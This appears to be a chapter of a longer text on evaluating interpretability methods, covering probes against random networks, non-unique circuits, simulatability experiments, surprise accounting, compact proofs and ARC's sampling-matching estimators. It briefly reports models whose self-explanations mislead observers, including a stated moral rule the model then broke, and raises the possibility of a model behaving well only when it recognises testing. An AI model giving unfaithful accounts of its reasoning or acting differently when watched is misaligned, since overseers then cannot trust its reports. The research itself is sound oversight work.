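In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The scanner measured so many points that some matched the photographs by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for explaining neural networks have similar problems, because several of them produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random.

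The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, in the way that a poll is an estimate of public opinion. The thing being estimated is a fact about a model *together with* a distribution of inputs, just as the importance of income in the lending model depended on a branch's customers. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

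$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\bigl[D\bigl(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here ℭ is the model with its input distribution, q is a question drawn from a distribution μ, q(ℭ) is the true answer, and S_e(q) is the answer that follows from the explanation. D measures how far apart the two answers are. A question might be what the model would output with a certain neuron switched off. The test of faithfulness is a special case in which every question is about what the model outputs when only the circuit works normally.

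An estimate also needs a measure of uncertainty and a test against alternatives. The simplest alternative is that the network has learned nothing relevant. To test this, researchers apply the same method to B copies of the network with random weights and count how many do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random copies that do at least as well}\}}{B+1}.$$

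If 4 out of 100 random copies do at least as well, for example, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05.

The paper tried this on probes, which are simple models trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. A successful probe may suggest that the network has learned to represent that information. The first experiment used BERT, an early language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes told positive sentences from negative ones much better than chance at every layer. But probes on 100 random copies of BERT also did well, and the real network's advantage was not statistically significant at any layer.

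Random networks can do this well because different words still produce different activations after passing through random layers. A probe can then learn for itself which words are positive. The information is present in the network, but the probe's success doesn't show that training put it there.

Other kinds of information passed the test. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, BERT's middle layers were significantly better than random ones. Another experiment tried to predict the location of places from their names using Pythia, a small language model. The model's representations of the words, before any further processing, explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The test can therefore distinguish what the layers have learned from what was already in the words.

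These experiments concern probes, so they don't show how many published circuits or attribution graphs would fail a similar test. Beating a random network is also a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. A circuit could pass it easily and still be one of many that fit the trained network equally well.

### When several circuits fit

Méloux and colleagues studied how often this happens in networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and returned 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was present. They found 85 circuits that reproduced this function perfectly. They then listed the ways to describe each circuit's neurons as logical steps, such as "both inputs are present", and found an average of 535.8 consistent descriptions per circuit.

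They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two step-by-step procedures for computing the function and looking for places in the network that carried them out. A place counted as a match only if changing an intermediate result in the procedure and making the corresponding change in the network led to the same output. Both procedures passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 places.

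The problem grew with the size of the network. As the number of neurons per hidden layer rose from two to five, the typical number of circuit descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, probably because it left fewer parts of the network unused, but training on more than about four brought no further reduction. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

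These counts make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Circuits can be nested, so two of the 85 may differ only by a neuron that isn't needed. The function also has only four possible inputs, which put few constraints on an explanation, whereas a language model's behaviour covers far more inputs. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear would have to show why.

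Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always settle which one to choose. In the medical network, the circuit with only neuron A and the circuit with only neuron B are equally simple, and each reproduces every warning. Asking more questions helps rule out circuits. If someone forces A on for a patient without a fever, the network issues a warning, but the circuit with only B predicts none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that once the questions include interventions on each neuron, only the circuit with both neurons fits.

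One reply is that explanations don't have to be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously, and several of the experiments above support it, because their results didn't require proof that no other explanation would fit. Activating the internal features for California produced "Sacramento", and removing a few parts of an image network made it worse at recognising one kind of spider. Basu and colleagues used a single attention head from their circuit to find the passage that contained an answer, and pointing the model to that passage improved its accuracy by up to 9%.

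Two leading research teams have also moved towards practical uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team once aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. One reason is that looking inside models is becoming more urgent for the people who monitor them, because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning.

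The reply is convincing for interventions that someone has tested, but it may not hold for others. A doctor who knows only about neuron A can predict every warning from a patient's temperature. An engineer who wants to stop the warnings might rely on the same explanation and switch off A, but B would still produce them. She could find B by trying every combination of neurons in a network this small, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal a second route.

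## Testing an explanation by predicting new behaviour

Someone who knows that a medical network issues a warning whenever a patient has a fever can predict what it will do with the next patient. Researchers can therefore test an explanation without looking inside the model. They give the explanation to an observer, who may be a person or another model, and check whether it helps the observer predict the model's outputs on new inputs. An explanation's simulatability is how much it improves these predictions.

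The test applies to explanations of any form, and it doesn't require the model to behave sensibly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". That is a bad policy, but an accurate description of it would be a useful explanation, because an auditor could predict that the model will refuse to give a recipe for a bath bomb and will answer a question about poisons.

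### Measuring the gain

The usual protocol has two phases. In the first, the observer sees an input, the model's answer and a changed version of the input, and predicts the model's answer to the changed version. In the second, the observer also sees an explanation of the original answer and predicts again. The explanation's value is the gain in accuracy, Acc(with) − Acc(without). Because an observer who already predicts well has little room to improve, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

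$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

A value of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative value means it misleads.

Suppose the lender in the first lending model refuses anyone who scores 0.50 or more, and tells the applicant with both warning signs that her loan was too large. An observer without an explanation assumes the lender will refuse every changed application too.

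| Change to the application | Lender's decision | Prediction without explanation | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller loan | Accept | Refuse | Accept |
| Adequate income | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| Different name | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Accuracy rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so the gain is 1/3 and the normalised gain is 1/2. The explanation is true, but it omits the fact that a higher income would also have been enough.

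Without the first phase, the explanation would get credit for the last row, which the observer predicts correctly anyway. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, observers predicted between 64% and 75% of answers correctly without any explanation.

The result also depends on what the observer sees in the first phase. When Mayne and colleagues hid the model's original answer as well as its explanation, the smallest of six related models went from the lowest gain to the highest. That model gives almost the same answer to everything, so an observer who has seen one answer can already predict most of the others, and the explanation adds little.

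Another version of the test trains the observer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares the accuracy of observers trained with and without explanations. The observers have the same architecture as the model they predict.

### Models that explain their own answers

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of inputs from seven datasets. Most questions required a yes-or-no prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease. For these questions, the changed input was another case from the same dataset that differed from the original in at most two features. Five language models acted as observers.

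Every model's explanations raised the observers' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11% to 37%. With the best explanations, observers made about a third fewer mistakes.

To test whether the explanations contained information about the particular model, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, including a drop from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. The gain fell in all five model families, and they take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the gain came from reasoning that a different model could supply.

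Part of the gain may come from correcting the observers' tendency to expect too much change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a new answer 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%. A good argument for the original answer might have this effect whoever wrote it.

Some explanations were seriously misleading. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. One case involved a car that would kill four men if it stayed on course and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Across the seven datasets, the average normalised gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas of this kind to 43%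 for questions about diabetes.

Explanations may help people much less than they help language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to changed versions of yes-or-no questions on general knowledge. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

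When language models did the same task, weak ones gained about 30 percentage points in accuracy and strong ones about 15. Some of this gain may come from the scoring, because the models first decided whether they could infer an answer at all, and an explanation that made them more willing to guess would also raise their accuracy. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so it is a poor substitute for a human observer.

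### Attributions put into words

The same protocol can measure how much the attribution of a single score reveals about other behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attributions can fail completely at this, but their theorems do not show how much attributions help in ordinary use. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared attributions with models' own explanations of their answers. Hong and Roth used MExGen to attribute the probability of an answer to parts of a passage, then turned the result into a sentence such as "The most important token for the model's prediction is 'Arthur'."

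Three language models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one Wikipedia passage. The observer saw a model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to the other. For Llama 3, the gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini as observer | DeepSeek-R1 as observer |
|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Most important sentence, quoted | +16.9 | +3.9 |
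| The same evidence, rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Model's justification, written after its answer | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Model's reasoning, written before its answer | +24.0 | +17.9 |

The pattern was similar for the other two models. Attributions to single words were useless, but quoting the top-ranked sentence helped GPT-5-mini more than the model's own justification did. Quoting a random sentence added only 4.5 points, so the attribution had picked out something relevant.

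However, the sentence may have helped because it contained the answer to the second question, rather than because it showed how the model works. The prompts printed in the paper give the observer the questions, the answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so a quoted sentence gives the observer text that otherwise only the model could read. This would explain why rewriting the evidence as a summary removed most of the gain.

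The model's reasoning has a similar problem. Llama 3's reasoning also helped the observer predict the other two models, by 18.2 points on average, so most of its benefit came from information about the passage. The reasoning was more helpful here than in Mayne and colleagues' experiments, where it helped less than explanations written for the user. This may be because it averaged only about 30 words here and over 700 in theirs.

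Attributions of a numerical score did no better in a test by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They computed SHAP values for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and had language models describe them in prose. Two language models then judged how far off each forecast was, choosing from four ranges:

| Information given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Forecast and its inputs | 36% |
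| With SHAP values | 38% |
| With SHAP values and the model's overall error | 42% |
| With all of these and the prose explanation | 39% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. An attribution isn't meant to show whether a forecast is accurate, so this task is a harsh test. But the prose didn't help in any of the other four experiments, including one in which the judges predicted how changed inputs would affect the forecast. In another, with abnormal inputs, the prose seemed to make the judges less likely to notice that a forecast was unreliable.

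More accurate attributions may not solve the problem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how well people could predict the decisions of a simulated AI that classified curves by the peaks and troughs in one region. Highlighting that region more accurately did not always improve their predictions. Even when the highlights were fully correct, only some participants learned to predict well.

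### Explanations of unusual behaviour

A reader who knows some medicine can guess why a model predicts a higher risk of heart disease for an older patient. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that is much harder to guess. In one example, the language model Gemma 3 explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 out of 30 responses to 1 out of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

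To find such cases, the researchers had a language model search many responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour. The model then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each case, editing the prompt and sampling new responses. Observers judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and as not changing it if the difference was at most 15 points. Edits that made no difference were still plausible, because the model had chosen to test them.

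Two Qwen models' explanations of their own behaviour did not improve the predictions of any of five observers, which ranged from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Karvonen and colleagues then trained each Qwen model on the findings of more than 20,000 investigations. The trained models' explanations helped the weak observers but made the strong ones less accurate. Training had taught the models to name specific causes and edits confidently, but these were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict many results from the conversation alone, so believing a wrong explanation was more likely to make their predictions worse.

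Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their results differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. This fits the finding that another model's explanation worked nearly as well. When a model decides for ordinary reasons, any competent account of those reasons helps an observer predict its decisions. Such an account doesn't help the observer predict the randomNum mistake, because that requires knowing about a peculiarity of this model.

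Karvonen and colleagues also gave observers three tools that describe a model's internal activations, and again found no gain. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output contained an explicit statement of the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where the link existed. The test excluded tools that intervene on the model, since using one would be close to running the experiment. It therefore doesn't show whether a circuit that researchers have checked by intervention would help.

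### Observers that ignore the explanation

A gain of zero can also mean that the observer didn't use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how smaller models would classify texts, such as film reviews or short biographies. These observers first saw examples with the smaller model's predictions and explanations of those predictions, then predicted its output on new texts.

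Explanations made little difference. On several datasets, observers who saw only the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7. The smaller model was wrong on half the test cases, so an observer who always gave the correct class would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, observers had to match at least 40% of the model's mistakes. They had probably classified the texts on their own and found the same ones difficult. Explicitly telling observers to imitate the smaller model generally lowered their scores.

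One way to prevent this is to replace the names of the classes with labels such as "Class 1". But Poché and colleagues showed that an explanation can then score well just by revealing which class each label stands for. They invented one that does only this, and it beat every real method they tested. It contains no information about how the smaller model works, but it lets observers go back to classifying the texts themselves.

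The researchers allow that observers may sometimes use explanations. Some gains were small but statistically significant, and they were clearest on a difficult task about emotions, where observers couldn't rely so much on their own judgement. The observers were also fairly small models that did not reason before answering. For future tests, the researchers recommend using several observers, adding more cases that the model gets wrong, and always comparing methods with an explanation that only leaks the labels.

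### Which inputs to change

In the lending example, the gain in the observer's accuracy depends on how the applications are changed, even though the model, the explanation and the observer stay the same. The explanation that the loan was too large raises accuracy from 0 to 100% if every changed application asks for a smaller loan, but does not raise it if every change is to the applicant's income or name.

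Hong and Roth found smaller differences of this kind with real questions. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 76% to 82% when the changed question included extra context, but lowered it from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 had written the changed question. With only 100 predictions for each type, these differences could be due to chance. Explanations also helped the weak and strong language models most on different types of question, partly because the strong model already predicted some types well without help.

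Mayne and colleagues describe several poor ways to choose test inputs. Changing one feature at a time can't show whether an explanation captures how features work together, as when a loan applicant needs both a smaller loan and a higher income to be approved. Random edits can produce a patient record with contradictory medical details.

If a new input differs too much from the one explained, predicting the model's answer tests what the observer knows about the model's other answers. Suppose a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight it would give for the bill, which the explanation doesn't include. When the researchers allowed inputs to differ in up to one, three or five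 features, the normalised gain fell as the limit rose.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded edits that changed the rate of a behaviour by between 15 and 50 points, which makes the right answers clear but omits moderate effects. The best set of changes to test depends on who needs the explanation. The applicant needs to predict the effects of changes she could make, while an auditor may care most about cases where the model is likely to be wrong. If an explanation helps only one of them, an average over both sets of changes could hide this.

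### Is predicting a behaviour the same as explaining it?

*Self-CTRL* judges an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model, because its purpose is to tell users what to expect. A stronger view is that an explanation of behaviour is good *exactly insofar* as it improves prediction. The argument for this can be set out in four premises:

1. A model's behaviour is what it outputs across a set of inputs.
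2. To understand the behaviour is to know how those outputs depend on the inputs.
3. Someone knows this to the extent that they can predict outputs they have not yet seen.
4. An explanation is good to the extent that it gives its reader understanding.

It follows that an explanation is good to the extent that it helps its reader predict. The first premise is only a definition, and the second is reasonable if the question is about behaviour rather than mechanism. The third and fourth are more doubtful.

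Suppose a bank gives an auditor a list of its model's decisions on every possible application. She can look up any case, so her predictions are perfect and the list has a normalised gain of 1. But she may not know which features matter or how the model treats low earners. She could work this out from the list, but she would have to find the pattern herself. She can therefore predict without understanding, which contradicts the third premise.

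A defender could reply that the auditor isn't really predicting and would fail without the list. Researchers can test for this by taking the explanations away. Hong and Roth trained small models to imitate a larger one, giving some of them its explanations as extra training material, and then tested them without the explanations. Only explanations consisting of the larger model's reasoning consistently helped. Quoting an important sentence had helped in the earlier test, but it didn't reliably help in this one.

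But taking the list away doesn't fully answer the objection, because the auditor could have memorised it. In a similar case, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change their behaviour. The models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, but their answers didn't include reasons. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* acknowledges that its participants could have learned to associate a highlighted shape with a decision without understanding the rule.

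The fourth premise makes the quality of an explanation depend on its reader. A complete list of a network's weights accurately describes its mechanism and determines all its outputs, but a doctor can't use it to predict anything. By this argument, the list is useless to her as an explanation, which seems right. Yet in Liu and Yang's experiments, GPT-6 Astra could explain small networks from their weights. A gain of zero for one reader therefore doesn't show that an explanation is false, since another reader may be able to use it.

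A positive predictive gain also doesn't show that an explanation is true. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, explanations by unrelated models improved predictions substantially, although those models had no access to the reasoning they were supposed to explain. Predictive gain therefore measures how useful an explanation is to a particular reader for particular inputs, and it can't replace checking whether the explanation is correct.

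A failed prediction can be more informative than a successful one if the explanation states a definite rule. GPT-5.2's stated rule was that it would not take active measures, but it then swerved when the men and women changed places. The swerve is evidence against that rule, regardless of how well any observer predicted it.

Someone who can run the model on a changed input doesn't need to predict its answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept this, but treat their test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. There is less reason to trust a method on such questions if it doesn't help when the right answers are known.

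## What a complete explanation would contain

The lending applicant's two attributions are complete in the sense that they add up to the difference between her score and the baseline's, but "complete" can mean at least three other things. A circuit is complete if nothing outside it is relevant to the behaviour. A description of a model is complete if it reproduces every output. An account of a model's average behaviour is complete if we can use it to answer any fair question about averages at least as accurately as by running the model on random inputs, for the same amount of computation.

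An explanation can be complete in one sense and not in another. The first two lending models have the same attributions but different scores, so the attributions alone don't determine the scores. Nor do they determine the average score over the four cases, which is 0.30 in the first model and 0.35 in the second. In the medical network with two fever neurons, a circuit with only one of them reproduces every warning but is incomplete as a circuit because it omits the other. Someone can also know a model's average output without knowing its output for any particular patient.

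A copy of a model's weights seems to explain nothing, although it reproduces every output and is complete as a circuit. Someone can use it to answer questions about averages, but only by running it on many inputs. A person who asks why a model refuses so many low earners wants to know why these weights produce that behaviour, and having another copy of the model doesn't answer that.

### The ideal explanatory text

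Philosophers of science have asked a similar question about ordinary events. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), Peter Railton described an "ideal explanatory text", which would contain everything relevant to why an event happened. For a broken window, it would include all the causes, the steps between them, and derivations of the laws that connect each step to the next. Nobody writes such texts, but in Railton's view a statement is explanatory to the extent that it gives information about the ideal text. "A ball hit it" therefore explains the broken window, even though it leaves out almost everything.

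On this view, an actual explanation supplies part of the text, and which part is useful depends on the question. The attributions of the applicant's score, the smaller loan that would have reversed her refusal and the circuit that computed the score can all belong to one text. Similarly, two accounts of the same film-review model could differ on which words mattered and both be correct. The text also contains the weights and the steps that lead from them to the refusals. A reader given only a copy of the weights would have to work out those steps.

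Railton's idea makes sense of partial explanations, but it doesn't give a way to measure how much of the text someone has. The Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety, has proposed two measures for neural networks.

### Surprise accounting

The older measure, surprise accounting, comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. It measures how surprising a behaviour remains once someone has an explanation of it, and adds a charge for the explanation:

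$$\text{total surprise}=\text{surprise of the explanation}+\text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has one bit of surprise. An explanation also uses one bit for each yes-or-no fact it relies on that could just as easily have been otherwise.

The Center's example is an electronic circuit, not part of a neural network. It is made of AND, OR and NOT gates and has eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. Its two halves use the same eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

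| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs could be TRUE or FALSE, so each takes one bit to specify. Specifying that the final gate is an OR rather than an AND also takes one bit. But an OR of two unrelated inputs is TRUE three times out of four, which reduces the bits needed for each output to log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415.

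The two halves have the same layout, so every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one connection of each pair has a NOT gate. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. Recording this for all 15 pairs takes 15 bits. The pattern makes the two halves disagree more often than they would by chance. The correlation between counterparts is −1 in the first layer, and it halves with each layer until it reaches −0.125 at the final gate. The probability of TRUE is then 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. This saves 15.08 bits, only 0.08 more than it takes to record the pattern.

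The pattern becomes useful once someone notices that each AND in the top half is matched by an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. The seven such pairs take seven bits to describe. By De Morgan's laws, "not both" means the same as "not the one or not the other", so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

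Surprise accounting shows the problem with explaining a behaviour by listing it. A list of all 256 outputs predicts the circuit perfectly but gives no reason why every entry is TRUE, so the total is still 256 bits. However, a language model that has memorised the capital of Australia may contain no deeper reason for answering "Canberra", and the Center accepts a lookup table of the model's memorised facts if no other explanation of them has a lower total.

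The measure also shows when to stop looking for structure. *AlgZoo*, the Alignment Research Center's set of small networks for researchers to explain, defines full understanding as a total surprise no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Picking one possibility out of 2ᵏ takes k bits. The designer of the Boolean circuit chose the top half at random and then fixed 23 yes-or-no features of the rest to make the output always TRUE. The best explanation also takes 23 bits, so there is probably no further structure to find.

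### Proofs of a model's performance

The final explanation of the Boolean circuit is also a proof that the circuit always outputs TRUE. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) require a proof for neural networks too, and use their understanding of a network's mechanism to prove a lower bound on its accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks had learned to give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and to copy whatever they attended to. The researchers used this understanding to develop 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy. Each combines a program that calculates a figure from the weights with an argument that the true accuracy can't be lower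 than that figure. They measure the length of a proof by how much calculation the program needs.

| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Also use the account of how each part works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Checking the parts separately cuts the calculation by a factor of about four million. The program needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers, and it assumes the least favourable order for them. The shortest proofs depend most on understanding the network, and they can guarantee more when that understanding is more accurate. Some proofs as short as the last one in the table guaranteed practically nothing. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of explanations, because a high guarantee shows that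 an explanation is accurate and a short proof shows that it is simple.

The guarantee falls because a proof must assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. A network contains many small irregularities that look like noise. In practice they mostly don't affect the answer, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing it in the wrong direction. The worst-case error grows from one part of the network to the next, which Gross and colleagues consider a key obstacle.

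The Center helped support this research but thinks that proofs are too strict for large networks, because it is hard to prove that something has *no* structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although everyone expects it because there is no sign of any pattern. The Center would allow this kind of reasoning in "heuristic explanations", which assume that parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Anyone can revise the conclusion if a new connection turns up. When the Center applied this approach to the networks that find the largest number, its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees. But unlike a correct proof, an estimate can overstate the accuracy, so anyone who relies on it has to trust that the search for connections was thorough.

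### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center has since concentrated on a second measure, which compares an explanation with random sampling. It wants to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, and such events may be too rare to appear in any test. The Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how understanding the model could help. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one case would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. But someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results.

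Let M be a network's architecture, θ its parameters and M_θ(x) its output, a single number, for input x. Sampling runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs, which gives an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.1, for instance, sampling takes 100 runs and has a squared error of 1% of the variance. The Center's first version of the principle says that every architecture has an estimator G that can do as well if it receives a suitable explanation π of the network:

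$$\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\bigr)^2\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

A suitable explanation π must exist for every choice of parameters, and the same π must work for every ε. Its length can be at most proportional to the number of parameters in the network. The estimator G must finish in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is roughly how long sampling takes. G must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

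This version has a loophole. If a lending model's average score is 0.30, π can consist of the number 0.30, and G can return it. The explanation is short and the estimate is quick and exact, but neither shows why the average is 0.30. Any standard that concerns a single number has this problem, because stating the number is always the shortest way to meet it.

To close the loophole, the Center gives the network a second input c, called the context, and asks for the average output in a randomly chosen context. The error then has to be small on average over contexts:

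$$\mathbb{E}_c\Bigl[\bigl(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\bigr].$$

The limits on time and length stay the same. For the lending model, c could specify a bank branch, and G would have to estimate the average score there. If there were only two branches, π could list both answers. But if the context consists of 100 random bits, there are about 10³⁰ answers, far too many for π to list. Since π can't depend on c, it has to contain information that helps across contexts, such as how the model combines income and loan size.

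A fair question, in this sense, is drawn at random rather than picked to defeat the explanation. The Center can't require G to be accurate in *every* context, because c might be a complicated computer program that the network then runs, and π can't describe a program that nobody has chosen yet. G may therefore be badly wrong in a few contexts. An auditor who asks about one small group of applicants has no guarantee that G is accurate for that group, just as a surrogate with high average fidelity may fail on a rare group.

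G must be mechanistic because it could otherwise ignore π and use sampling. Suppose a rough argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and G then runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because those 100 outputs give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the other inputs. It could return 1 only if π provided such a reason.

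The Center expects good explanations to exist because a large departure from a simple estimate is unlikely to be an accident. For example, a circuit might output TRUE when both inputs are true in each of the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃). Each pair is true a quarter of the time, so an estimator that treats the pairs as unrelated gets 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, and π can correct the mistake by including the fact that x₂ is in both pairs.

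Some departures happen by chance. For example, a network might depend on only 10 of its 100 input bits and happen to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Here π should identify the 10 bits, and G should try the combinations. If G has time for only 512, it can assume that the rest are evenly split between 0 and 1, which is still slightly better than sampling. Because of cases like this, the principle is limited to matching sampling. The Center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

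### Results for random networks

The Center started with problems that involve no training, so they contain no learned structure and π can be empty. One is to estimate the fraction of directions that lie inside all of k random half-spaces. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat surface through the origin, so it contains half of all directions. A crude estimate is therefore 1/2ᵏ, but the correct answer depends on how the half-spaces overlap. In two dimensions, for example, two half-spaces that face 60 degrees apart share a third of all directions, while the crude estimate is a quarter.

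The Center's algorithm adds one half-space at a time. After each step, it replaces the exact description of the overlap with the closest polynomial of limited degree to keep the description from growing too large. At the end, it can calculate the polynomial's average exactly. A smaller ε allows time for a higher-degree polynomial, which makes the answer more accurate. The algorithm matches sampling in theory and in practice. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same approach can estimate the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, and the permanent of a random matrix, which resembles the determinant but is much harder to compute.

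The largest success so far concerns neural networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output when its inputs follow a normal distribution.

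The average output of one neuron is easy to calculate. If its input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and it outputs the input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Later neurons are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer normal. Wu and colleagues therefore keep track of each layer's cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with means, variances and covariances. The higher cumulants are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far a layer's distribution is from normal. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer, up to a chosen order K, without running the network on any input.

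Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers and a small enough ε, the best version of the algorithm takes time O(n/ε²), where n is the number of neurons per layer. Sampling takes O(n²/ε²), so the algorithm is faster by a factor of about n. The proof covers networks whose neurons apply polynomials, but the experiments used the more common kind of neuron described above. With 256 neurons per layer and the same number of operations for both methods, the algorithm's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's in networks with two hidden layers, and about 10 to 100 times smaller in networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling when K reached 4.

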